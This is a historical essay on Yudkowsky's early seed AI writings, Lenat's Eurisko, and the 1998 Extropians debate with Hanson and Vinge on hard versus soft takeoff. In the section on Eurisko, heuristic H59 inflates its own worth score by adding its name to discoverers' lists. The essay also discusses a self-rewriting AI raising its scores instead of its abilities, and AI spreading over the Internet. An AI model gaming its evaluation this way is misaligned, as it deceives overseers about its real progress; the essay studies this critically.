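Much of the third and fourth steps depends on "architectural" domdules for things that matter in every domain, such as causality and goals. Because the domains share these modules, an AI that had learned to look for anomalies in one domain could also look for them in cash flow after some experience.

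Getting the modules to work together is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky also sketched a simplified AI called Chrystalyn, and he wouldn't have been surprised if any two of its domdules could cooperate only when the programmer of one knew about the other. Elisson, the seed AI of the 1998 text, was supposed to integrate new representations and learn new domains by itself, alter itself, and adjust automatically when its architecture changed. Chrystalyn had none of these abilities, which are most of what separates a seed AI from an ordinary program with many modules.

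### A codic cortex

The reader who quoted the passage on vision also asked whether the AI would start in a simple two-dimensional world or with full vision and natural language. Yudkowsky answered that it needed no artificial world because it already had code, which was a richer world than any human's. "What we need is not 2.5D vision," he wrote, "we need 2.5D code." Marr had used "2½-D" for the stage between the flat image and the solid object. Yudkowsky wanted similar stages between individual lines of code and the purpose of the whole program.

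Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a "codic cortex", a module that would do for programs what the visual cortex does for images. People have no such module, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to produce a picture pixel by pixel. By September 1998, he was arguing that an AI with a codic cortex wouldn't need a programming language at all. It would perceive the machine's low-level instructions directly, as people perceive the shape of a chair without doing geometry.

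Yudkowsky (2000) gave the fullest explanation in *What is a codic cortex?*, which came in May, six days after he announced the new version. He described how a person reads a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The reader goes line by line, recalls what each line should do, and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of how the lines correspond to the argument and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. The argument can then easily be wrong.

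A codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of working memory, and pick out its features automatically. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, it should notice when a program follows a pointer without first checking whether the pointer is null, much as the eye registers an edge. A pointer is a stored memory address, and a program that tries to follow a null one, which leads nowhere, will usually crash. He suggested that the cortex could run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to build a statistical picture of what the line does. This would catch many mistakes, although 1,100 inputs could still miss the one that causes a failure.

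Yudkowsky defined a codic cortex narrowly. It supplies perceptions but doesn't write code, and the rest of the mind has to form concepts from those perceptions before it can design anything. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, does some of the same things but isn't a codic cortex. Similarly, a spreadsheet isn't a "budgetary cortex", because it doesn't support forming concepts about budgets.

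### One round of improvement

Suppose the AI examines the source code of its routine for finding analogies. The four steps might go as follows.

The code module first represents the routine, with its loops, its data and the calls it makes to other routines. Codelets notice that the routine sorts the same list each time it goes round a loop, and that nothing changes the list in between. To understand this, the system has to recognize that the sorting is there to make lookups fast, and that sorting once is enough for that purpose. It then invents a version that sorts the list once, before the loop. It tests the old and new versions on the same inputs and, if the results agree, installs the new one. The AI now finds the same analogies with less computing power, and can use the rest to look for further improvements.

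This is a limited kind of self-improvement. Similarly, an optimising compiler that compiles its own source code produces a faster compiler. But the new compiler still gives the same output as the old one, so compiling it again gains nothing. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 1998 when he wrote that an AI without architectural understanding "can only optimize optimizers". With that understanding, it could write new abilities or design a better AI.

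In the example, a more ambitious change would replace the whole method of finding analogies with one that finds deeper analogies. Better still, the AI could improve the code module, since that module helps with every later change. Yudkowsky expected most of the difficulty to come just before this stage and fast progress to follow it.

The design is most convincing on representing and noticing, for which Yudkowsky proposed mechanisms. He explains "invent" only briefly, as the AI starting with a goal and creating a design that fulfils it, and doesn't say how the AI would do this. Two years earlier, he had compared the gap between understanding an idea and inventing it to the gap between checking an answer and finding one. A codic cortex would help with checking, but it would help with finding only if good designs lie close enough to the existing code for a search to reach them.

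### The AI advantage

Yudkowsky also thought that an AI with human abilities would be far more capable than a human, and he called the reason "the AI advantage". In the 1998 text, he illustrated this by combining Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997. In the simplest combination, Kasparov wonders how to get a queen to a certain square and "blinks out" for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue checks a million moves. In a closer combination, his view of any position already reflects a million possibilities. He may still consider only a dozen positions, but they are the dozen most plausible ones five moves ahead.

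The same would apply to programming. An AI that combined human-like judgement with fast, exact computation could watch large stretches of code run in detail, and Yudkowsky expected debugging to become "incredibly easy". A program with all the human abilities would therefore be well past human level. One with only some of them might still reach human level because the AI advantage would make up for the missing abilities, which matters for a program that starts out dumber than its makers.

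People already combine their judgement with computers, as Damien Sullivan pointed out that same month, but an AI could combine the two more closely by making the search part of its thinking. A person with a chess program has to type in a position and read the answer off a screen, so they can't consult it in the middle of every thought.

But that takes more than putting a Kasparov and a Deep Blue in the same machine, for a reason Yudkowsky himself gave in May 2000. As he understood it, Deep Blue analysed millions of individual positions but didn't look for patterns that recurred across them. Kasparov's strength was reasoning about such patterns. The combined machine would therefore need a part that turned a million positions into a few facts Kasparov's judgement could use, and neither he nor Deep Blue had one. In Yudkowsky's design, the domdules were meant to do this, so the AI advantage depends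 on whether people can build them.

### Eurisko

Yudkowsky considered Eurisko, a program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, "the best existing example of a seed AI", and of any kind of AI. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* shows what the program could do and how far it was from rewriting itself.

Lenat's earlier program, AM, explored mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of code that defined concepts. It worked well until the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, when most changes produced rubbish. Lenat and Brown wrote in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM's ultimate limitation was apparently its inability to discover powerful new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it opened up. Eurisko was supposed to discover heuristics as well as concepts. It stored both in the same format, so its heuristics could operate on one another, and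 it gave each a "worth" score.

This worked badly at first because each heuristic consisted of two chunks of code, an "if" and a "then", some over a page long. Lenat gradually divided them into many small, specialised slots. As the average chunk shrank from 60 lines to 3, changes to a heuristic began to produce useful new ones.

In one small case, Eurisko improved the way it improved itself. It had tried to generalise a successful heuristic by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version's conditions marked it as relevant much more often, but it never was, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tested them, and permanently kept one that prohibited that substitution in a heuristic's conditions.

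Eurisko's most famous success was in a tournament of the wargame Traveller, in which players spend a trillion "credits" on a fleet of spaceships. The rules were more than a hundred pages long, and Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. Eurisko then simulated about 10,000 battles between its own designs, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. Most human players brought about twenty big ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won in 1981, though nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

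Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat was happy with this, since the aim was to win the tournament, but he didn't claim that the program had learned much about naval warfare.

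About every twelve hours of Eurisko's running time, he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won without the other.

The program also did useful work on three-dimensional computer chips, designing a small device that computes two logical functions at once. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to elementary mathematics, perhaps because so many people had already explored the subject.

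### Where Eurisko stalled

Eurisko's work on programs, including its own, is the most relevant to Yudkowsky's purposes. Lenat gave it descriptions of two hundred common functions in the programming language Lisp and of about half of its own functions. It found a flaw in the version of Lisp it was running on, which made one test for equality needlessly slow. It sometimes improved its own code by replacing that test with a faster one, but most of these substitutions introduced bugs.

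Eurisko succeeded at programming only when it changed functions that Lenat had already broken into small, labelled pieces. Other code was "opaque" to it, and nearly every change it made to that code did damage. Lenat also let Eurisko modify its main control loop, but every attempt produced bugs, which he attributed partly to its "inadequate mastery of programming".

Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that Eurisko's main acknowledged weakness was its inability to program new domains, and he took this as a precedent for an AI getting stuck at the architectural stage. A codic cortex was meant to solve this kind of problem by making code intelligible to the AI. Lenat's results support the idea that representation is crucial, because the same methods of changing heuristics became productive only after he reorganised the code. But he and his colleagues did much of that reorganising themselves, with Eurisko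 helping only later, whereas a seed AI would have to do it for code nobody had prepared.

Eurisko encouraged Yudkowsky more than this record justifies. He regarded it as the only attempt so far at a complete artificial mind, and found it "oddly comforting" that there was no long history of failure. But by his own definition, a seed AI must understand its source code and rewrite its architecture, and Eurisko could do neither. It was a good example of a program that improves its heuristics under supervision.

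### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the highest possible score. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so good. When he monitored it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko rewarded heuristics for taking part in valuable discoveries and judged this by a list of names, so a rule that edited the list would score well whether or not it discovered anything. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguards he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code in a protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify.

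Another fault fixed itself. Eurisko wrote a heuristic to the effect that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic was machine-written too, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Lenat's solution to the H59 problem, a subsystem that the program can't modify, is hard to use in a seed AI. Yudkowsky treated it as a shortcut suitable for simpler programs. If a seed AI can rewrite the part that judges its improvements, it could repeat the H59 problem by raising its scores instead of its abilities. If it can't, that part stays only as good as the programmers made it while the rest of the AI improves. In the 1998 text, Yudkowsky opposed fixed rules like Asimov's laws and relied instead on the design of the AI's goals.

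### What Yudkowsky had built

Yudkowsky did not test any of this on a working seed AI in these years. In June 1999 the same reader asked if he had started to build "this beast", and he answered that he was designing a programming language in which people could eventually write it. *The Plan to Singularity* described even Chrystalyn, the simplified version, as "simply an idea". He estimated that turning that idea into a design would take at least a month of thought, and said the same of Elisson.

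## The September 1998 debate: would human-level AI quickly become superhuman?

Max More's question, which prompted Yudkowsky to write *Coding a Transhuman AI*, came out of a debate that Robin Hanson organised in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that nobody stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people, including Drexler, Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good, to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, though Good did not, and Vinge replied to each. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list.

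Vinge wrote in his replies that most people he met found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step from there to superintelligence. Max More, by contrast, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that anything drastically better would follow at once.

More granted that it would be easy to make a human-level AI think faster. But he argued that it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would still have a human imagination. He saw no reason to expect it to succeed quickly at raising its own intelligence. Humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to raise it. Speed alone wouldn't change that, because a community of scientists can already divide up the work that one very fast mind would do. He thought that without better ideas about what intelligence is, the improvement might take years, decades or even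 centuries.

He also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world overnight, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would have to work at their pace most of the time.

### Computing power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, answered More on 7 September with extracts from his own web page. He called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and could therefore be answered. Part of his answer was the AI advantage, which would make a program with every human ability a far better programmer than it needed to be to improve on a human-level mind. The rest was a model of how far a program could get by working on itself:

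1. The AI's computing power and its efficiency together determine its intelligence. Efficiency here means how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of computing power.
2. A more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code, so it becomes more efficient.
3. Greater efficiency makes the AI more intelligent on the same hardware, which leads back to step 2.

Yudkowsky gave no formula for step 2, writing only that efficiency rises with intelligence in some "non-obvious" way. The outcome depends on how much it rises. The AI soon stalls if each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, but it keeps improving if each gain leads to another at least as large.

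He called the point where the second pattern begins the "Transcend Point". In the definition Hanson quoted in his reply the next day, each increment of intelligence at this point increases efficiency enough to produce an equal or greater increment of intelligence, or at least one that "sustains the reaction". At a later "Singularity Point", the AI also becomes able to increase its computing power.

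Yudkowsky guessed that an AI has to understand its own architecture to reach the Transcend Point, since otherwise it can only speed up the routines it already has. An AI with that understanding could also spread to other computers on the Internet. He expected a long bottleneck at this stage, but wrote that "once the AI breaks through, it will go all the way." The jump would start below human intelligence, pass it quickly, and stop only at a level where the AI could create rapid infrastructure, such as nanotechnology.

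### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Yudkowsky's. Suppose an AI has an intelligence of 100 on some scale and a fixed amount of computing power. It rewrites part of its code and gains 10 points. The extra intelligence lets it find another improvement, and so on, with each gain a constant multiple of the last.

| Size of each gain, relative to the last | After 5 gains | After 10 gains | After 20 gains | Result |
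|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 119 | 120 | 120 | Stalls |
| 1 | 150 | 200 | 300 | Grows in a straight line |
| 1.2 | 174 | 360 | 1,967 | Runs away |

With a multiple of 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. With a multiple of 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and grow without limit. The Transcend Point is where the multiple reaches 1. In Yudkowsky's account, the multiple would stay below 1 while the AI could only speed up its routines, and would rise above 1 once the AI understood how they fitted together.

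The table lists the gains but not how long each one takes. If the AI needs a year for every rewrite, the runaway in the bottom row takes twenty years to make it about twenty times as intelligent, which is slower than people imagine when they hear "explosion". An AI can therefore pass the Transcend Point and still improve slowly enough for people to observe the process.

The AIs in all three rows run on the same hardware. The argument from Moore's law required only faster computers, but in this model a program with adequate hardware can still be stuck until its design improves.

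Yudkowsky still thought that reaching the Transcend Point "almost certainly" required some minimum of computing power. A vastly superhuman mind might be able to write a program that reached the Singularity on a Mac Plus, a home computer from the 1980s, but he didn't think any human or seed AI could. He thought the amount of computing power might matter as much as the architecture, and that the wrong amount could cause a bottleneck at almost any level of intelligence, perhaps even above the human level. He thought a lasting halt above the human level was unlikely, but admitted that he couldn't see that far.

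He also gave a better reason for More's doubt than More had. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might reflect a bottleneck that every kind of mind runs into. He wrote that "the same place as all the other sentients" was a reasonable guess for where AIs would get stuck.

Yudkowsky replied that the human brain never went through the self-improvement loop. Genes produce a process that optimises itself and then wires up the brain according to a plan the genes also supply. The finished brain doesn't redesign the process or the plan. We therefore can't infer from human intelligence where a mind that rewrites itself would stop improving. The argument also answers More's remark about cognitive scientists, since they have never been able to edit their own brains. But it gives no reason to think that a mind with that ability would get far.

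### A hundred times the brain's computing power, or a tenth

Yudkowsky then asked how much computing power it would take to run a seed AI at all. People usually assumed that Moore's law would supply enough hardware and doubted that anyone would know how to program it. He reversed this view and considered two cases.

In one scenario, human programmers are much worse at building minds than the process that wires the brain. A crude and barely conscious seed AI might then need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Twenty years later, it might take up 10% of the world's Internet and still run very slowly. But if this AI ever reached the Transcend Point, its inefficiency would become an advantage. Once it learned to use hardware as well as the brain does, it would need only 1% of the machine to match its old intelligence, leaving the other 99% free. By the time it had used the rest,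 it would probably have found an even more efficient design.

In the other case, human programmers do better than the brain's wiring process. A seed AI might then match human ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power, because the AI advantage would make up for the human mental abilities it lacked. It could run on the Internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer twenty years later. But it would have no spare hardware to expand into, and it might never become more efficient than its makers had made it. The AI could therefore stay at the human level for years, through two or three more doublings of computing power. Yudkowsky thought it would eventually surpass that level, within ten years at most.

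The model implies that an AI written by bad programmers will jump sharply in ability after the breakthrough, while one written by good programmers will stall. The outcome depends on how much room the AI has to improve within the hardware it already occupies.

In the second case, only faster computers can get the AI unstuck, so the ten-year limit depends on something the model was supposed to make less important. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so an AI that began with a tenth of the brain's power would end with ten times the brain's power. That might be enough, but Yudkowsky didn't show that it would be. If a design is stuck because each gain leads to another only half as large, a faster computer makes the AI more intelligent but doesn't necessarily start the loop of self-improvement.

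On 18 September, Yudkowsky claimed that he could build a transhuman AI within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain. With substantially less, he said, it would probably take ten, and he thought a large share of the Internet as it then stood would be enough. On this view, humanity could have a Singularity without any technical progress outside his own field, and he wrote, "We passed the point of no return in 1996."

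In November 1996, Yudkowsky had calculated that the hardware would not be ready until 2021. Two years later he thought it was already there, and only the program and the people to write it were missing. But eleven days before making this claim, he had allowed that even a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's computing power. On 10 September he had also called symbol formation, meaning how the AI would form its concepts, "the major design gap" in his AI. He estimated that the project would take five years, although he didn't yet know how to design this central component.

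### A few big wins or many small insights

Hanson replied to the model on 8 September. He asked what Yudkowsky's conclusions were based on if superintelligence was unlike anything in history. Hanson drew three lessons from humans' very long record of improving themselves. First, smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but people make the easy and valuable improvements first, and these two effects work against each other. Second, growth is social, in that a whole economy improves together and no single creature improves itself alone. Third, easy improvements with large effects are rare, so most growth comes from an accumulation of small ones. He thought that experience with writing AI programs showed the same thing. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find "a very long stream of easy big win improvements" in its own design.

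Yudkowsky answered the same day, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work." He expected a series of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where people intervened or added hardware. He reasoned that each gain in intelligence would either bring enough efficiency to sustain further gains or fail to, so progress would be either very easy or very hard. He described AI research as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". The wins he listed were Eurisko, Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the speech-recognition program Hearsay II, and Copycat, a program that finds analogies.

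On 10 September Hanson argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, Yudkowsky should be able to write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson considered this plainly false and concluded that the years of reading and experience programmers need must supply many small insights. He also brought up Lenat, whose program Eurisko was on Yudkowsky's list. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big improvements, and he had moved on to Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast number of small pieces of everyday knowledge.

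Yudkowsky wrote the page in five sentences. For neural networks, he wrote that you catch a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. For Eurisko, he wrote that heuristics which apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. He compared these ideas to general relativity, whose central idea fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. He thought that made it one large, complicated insight rather than many small ones. On Cyc, he wrote that "Lenat's wrong." He thought the project had failed at all its major goals, and that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones.

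The five sentences show that the ideas are easy to state, which Hanson hadn't denied. His test was whether the sentences would make a reader an expert, and Yudkowsky agreed that understanding takes years. The dispute is over what people learn in those years. If a student of relativity spends them on geometry, worked problems and the mistakes of earlier physicists, Hanson can count all of these as small insights. Yudkowsky partly accepted this when he described science as a structure of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones.

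Yudkowsky also pointed to the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, as a breakthrough after a long period of little change. Hanson replied that such breakthroughs raised the rate of growth but didn't produce a sudden jump in the level. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, didn't rise a hundredfold in a few years. On this view, history might lead you to expect another rise in growth rates, which is a much weaker claim than "AI gods in a few weeks".

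Yudkowsky answered that evolution had raised human intelligence, which had then advanced culture and increased population, but that greater intelligence hadn't sped up evolution or directly produced more intelligence. Two days earlier, he had described humans as a case of A being optimised by B, and a seed AI as C being optimised by C. If he was right, Hanson's examples lacked the loop in dispute, in which intelligence directly improves itself. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky had no example of the loop either, so history could neither support nor refute his forecast.

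John Clark, another member of the list, pointed out that an explosion might not need big wins. He asked what would happen if progress did take a billion small insights, but the rate of discovering them increased astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why the rate should increase so much, and that he would rather talk about Vinge. Yudkowsky took up Clark's position two weeks later, when he wrote that his argument from feedback held "even if there are no big wins".

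### Vinge on hard and soft takeoff

Hanson had wanted to discuss Vinge from the start. On 7 September he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept enormous changes over a billion years, but that Vinge expected the same changes within a few years of the first superhuman AI. The claim was therefore radical because of its timing, for which Hanson could find no supporting analysis. When More challenged the timing, Vinge had referred him to a reply to Bostrom, which restated the analogy with evolution from Vinge's 1993 essay.

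Hanson tried to restate the analogy as a testable claim, that "progress" speeds up as processors do. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while the processors, human brains, ran at the same speed, and that in the twentieth century computers had become vastly faster without much increase in economic growth. Hal Finney suggested that computers might be too weak to contribute noticeably until they pass some threshold. Hanson agreed that they could make a difference, but said that without a fairly direct relationship between speed and growth, nobody could tell whether the difference would be large enough.

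Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing analysis himself. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to check, and that people could debate it only through a specific model whose assumptions they could challenge. Hanson found Yudkowsky's model too unusual to represent what Vinge had meant, and so opaque that people spent their time trying to understand it. If Vinge couldn't or wouldn't defend his claims, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had given no coherent analysis of them. Yudkowsky replied, "Vinge is _busy_." He cared about what would actually happen to Earth, and thought Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it.

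Vinge's own message reached the list on 16 September. Vinge divided the future into three possibilities: the Singularity doesn't happen, or it comes with "a hard takeoff", or with "a soft takeoff". He connected AI with a high possibility of a hard takeoff. Then, calling it "really foolish", he ranked the scenarios from most to least likely:

1. A very hard takeoff in a system made up of many small computing elements spread over a network.
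2. No Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Enhancement of human intelligence, tied with "Metaman", a scenario in which people and their technology gradually form a single superorganism. He expected Metaman to have a very gentle takeoff.

Vinge didn't define the two kinds of takeoff or say why he favoured the hard kind. He ranked second a future he had described in his replies to the commentators, in which large software systems keep collapsing under their own complexity. There he had invented a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, but his ranking means that he, like Yudkowsky, thought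 the outcome might depend on whether anyone could design the program.

The terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" were in use before the message of 16 September. In replies that Hanson was already quoting on 7 September, Vinge wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He also imagined a hard takeoff during an arms race between two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other and take bigger and bigger risks in the final hours, and Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event". He also applied the term "soft-takeoff" to a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Hanson's comment, to which Vinge was replying, had already put "soft take-off" in quotation marks when describing Vinge's views, so the phrase must be older than the replies. Vinge used both terms as though his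 readers would understand them, and there is no evidence here of who coined them.

Hanson gave up on getting a defence of the timing, writing "O.K. Uncle" the same day. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. He said Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but was not willing to elaborate on or defend them. This was a fair description of Vinge's message, which gave a ranking without reasons.

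### The loop in symbols

By 17 September Hanson thought Yudkowsky was the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth, so he asked him for his best argument. Hanson listed processes that might serve as evidence, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and the performance of learning programs, and asked which ones Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. "None, of course," Yudkowsky answered. He said that because he had written *Coding a Transhuman AI*, he didn't need to reason from analogies. He also objected to the suggestion that he was alone, naming Moravec and Drexler as allies. Yudkowsky hypothesized that a mind a few times more intelligent than a human would very quickly reach nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence, and wrote that the valid reasons for believing this were accessible only through technical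 knowledge.

This was hard for Hanson to argue with, because it told him that the evidence was in a design that nobody had built. On 24 September he made the claim more precise by translating it into algebra. Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, accepted the translation with the word "Exactly". It uses P for computing power, O for optimisation and I for intelligence. When the AI works on one of the three, the rate of improvement depends on the current values of all of them:

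- P′ = A(P, O, I)
- O′ = B(P, O, I)
- I′ = C(P, O, I)

The AI is stuck when all three rates are zero, meaning it can't design better chips, optimise its existing abilities or invent new ones. Yudkowsky assumed that A would stay at zero until very late, because a young AI couldn't do hardware research. That leaves O and I. With O held constant as a simplification, the first gain in intelligence is C(P, O, I). Putting the increased intelligence back into C gives the second gain, and so on. If the sum of these gains is small, the AI has hit a bottleneck, and if it is large, the AI has broken through. The table above shows this calculation for the case where C returns a fixed multiple of the previous gain.

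Hanson pointed out that this described a breakthrough without showing that one was likely. Yudkowsky answered that for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y) has a solution that is "either flat or sharp". On 25 September he added that he saw no realistic way to get steady progress out of the model.

This is mathematically wrong. If y′ = 1/y, then y grows like the square root of time, so its growth keeps slowing but never stops. If y′ = y, then y grows exponentially, which Yudkowsky mentioned in the same message as being the familiar course of technology. His preferred equation was t′ = e^t, where t is the level of technology, and it does reach infinity in a finite time. But Hanson was asking whether progress follows that equation or one of the slower ones.

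Hanson then described an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which would either fail or make it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can evaluate and implement any one idea in less time. But it starts with the ideas that are easiest and most likely to work, so later it has to go through more ideas to find a good one, and a good one takes more work. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of improving it further.

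On 27 September, Yudkowsky welcomed the argument and agreed that progress at any one level of intelligence would start easily and then slow down, as it had with AM and Eurisko. But he was thinking of a succession of levels. He asked Hanson to imagine someone climbing a ladder whose arms grow on each rung, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few tries, waiting won't help, and "the climber shall hang there until a human comes along". If the climber can reach it, the arms start growing again.

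Human societies don't behave like this, he argued, because they contain many levels of ability. Sooner or later a genius ends any bottleneck, but then grows old before the breakthrough can go very far. An AI is a single mind, which Yudkowsky compared to a world where all physicists are equally intelligent. They would not discover Newton's theory of gravity until they were all Newtons, and would then get no further than Newton could until they all became Einsteins.

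Both analogies assume that the steps are far apart. A climber goes up steadily if the rungs of the ladder are close together, and physicists who could improve by a hundredth of a Newton at a time wouldn't have to wait for centuries. Yudkowsky had said that his argument didn't depend on big wins, but here he expected the key steps to be "changes to the fundamental architecture", which are big wins.

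He had one argument for sharpness that didn't need them. Computers and people work at such different speeds that an AI would be unlikely to improve at a pace humans find natural. It would either exhaust the potential of its design within a few hours or run so slowly that it would take centuries, and the programmers would then change something and try again. This is plausible for a program picked at random, but programmers would stop a run that was going to take centuries and add hardware or better code until it did something useful in a few months. People might well see a self-improving AI at that pace before they saw one that finished within hours.

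Hanson replied that his argument applied to architecture too, because the programmers also have a list of ideas for fundamental changes and try the best ones first. Yudkowsky answered, in a second message that he forwarded to the mailing list on 1 October, that Hanson was looking at the wrong list of ideas. Yudkowsky meant the levels that the AI pushes itself through, not those its programmers try. Each time the AI's intelligence jumps, he argued, it can think of a new list. If it can't, the jump was too small and the AI has hit a bottleneck.

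Suppose that in the earlier illustration each gain is at first 1.2 times the last, but the multiple drops by 0.1 every time because the best ideas have been used. Intelligence rises from 100 to about 160 after five gains and 183 after ten, and never reaches 184. The AI starts beyond the Transcend Point and falls back below it. Its progress is respectable but gradually runs out, so it is neither flat nor sharp. If every gain instead brings a new list of ideas as good as the old one, the multiple stays at 1.2 and the AI reaches nearly 2,000 after twenty gains.

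In their shared notation, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the shape of C. Hanson asked why it was more realistic for C to be "strongly convex", meaning that each additional unit of intelligence speeds up further improvement by more than the last did. Yudkowsky's design was a reason to think an AI could change itself, but it didn't show how the difficulty of finding the next change would grow. Hanson's evidence came from economies, students and engineers, none of which rewrite their own minds. On 28 September Hanson wrote that the two of them "seem to be going in circles".

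## "The Plan to Singularity" (1999 to 2000): seed AI as a project with a deadline

Seven months after his exchange with Hanson ended, Yudkowsky thought he saw how to get a seed AI built. On 28 April 1999, he wrote in his notes that he might be able to "map out the full Path to the Singularity". The resulting document, *The Plan to Singularity*, covers programming languages, patents, fundraising and what to do after a nuclear war. He announced it to the Extropians list on New Year's Day 2000 with a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon" (Yudkowsky, 2000, in *SITE*).

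Version 1.0.10, from 25 April 2001, opens with a note in which Yudkowsky calls much of the plan obsolete. By then, the nonprofit he had proposed in the plan, the Singularity Institute, existed, and he thought a small private team might be enough. He kept the older strategy as a fallback. The wording of this version may differ in places from what the list's members read in January 2000.

### An industry to build a mind

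In 1998 Yudkowsky had said he could build a transhuman AI in five years with a Manhattan Project to help him. He didn't have those resources, and in "The Plan to Singularity" he wrote that a mind is too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He wanted to follow the model of the Web, where small teams had written the core protocols and the rest of the world had supplied the content. His group would write the core of an AI and release it as open source, meaning that anyone could read, use and change the code. He expected companies to build on it because it would save them money.

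The product was to be what Yudkowsky called "mundane AI", a tool that helps programmers find bugs and maintain large systems. He estimated that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a significant cut in the cost of software would support an industry. Customers would also be teaching the AI about source code, the subject a seed AI most needs to master.

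He found the stages by starting from Elisson, the full seed AI of the 1998 text, and working backwards. In the order in which people would build them, the main ones were:

1. Flare Zero, a partial version of a new programming language. It would be easy to explain and quickly useful, so it would win programmers and credibility for the AI project.
2. Aicore One, or Chrystalyn, the simplified AI. A company would write a module for its own subject, and the framework would supply planning, prediction and causal analysis. This would give people a reason to write modules, including some that understand programs.
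3. Flare One and Flare Two, the complete language, with the AI built first into the editing tools and then into the language. System libraries would become modules, so the AI could use ordinary software by itself.
4. Aicore Two, with a "Planetary AI Pool" through which AIs everywhere would exchange heuristics. The pool would put far more computing power into improving them.
5. The self-optimizing compiler, which would let the AI read and rewrite every part of its own program.
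6. Aicore Three, whose modules would learn to work together without a programmer to connect them. It would supply most of the parts for a seed AI.
7. Elisson, which would redesign itself to become more intelligent than people.

Flare was to be an "annotative" language. It would store programs and data as XML, a text format that puts labelled tags around each item, so people and programs could attach notes to anything. For example, a line that calculates overtime pay could have notes on the regulation it implements and the other rules that depend on it. An AI could read these notes and add its own. Chrystalyn's codelets were supposed to attach simple facts to data, and Flare would make it easy for them to attach facts to programs too.

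None of this existed. Yudkowsky had over half a megabyte of notes on the Flare programming language but no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware". He could have written the early AI in Python, but he wanted to put most of the initial resources into Flare. An institute that worked only on AI, he reasoned, might wait years for its first success.

The early stages of the plan fit Hanson's view of progress well. Hanson had argued in 1998 that growth comes from many small improvements across a whole economy, and Yudkowsky spent most of the plan trying to organise such improvements. Yudkowsky worried that the Planetary AI Pool would collect all the "easy wins" in its first two days and then produce nothing interesting. The pool would have more computers than any one AI but no greater intelligence, so it could only get through the same list of ideas faster.

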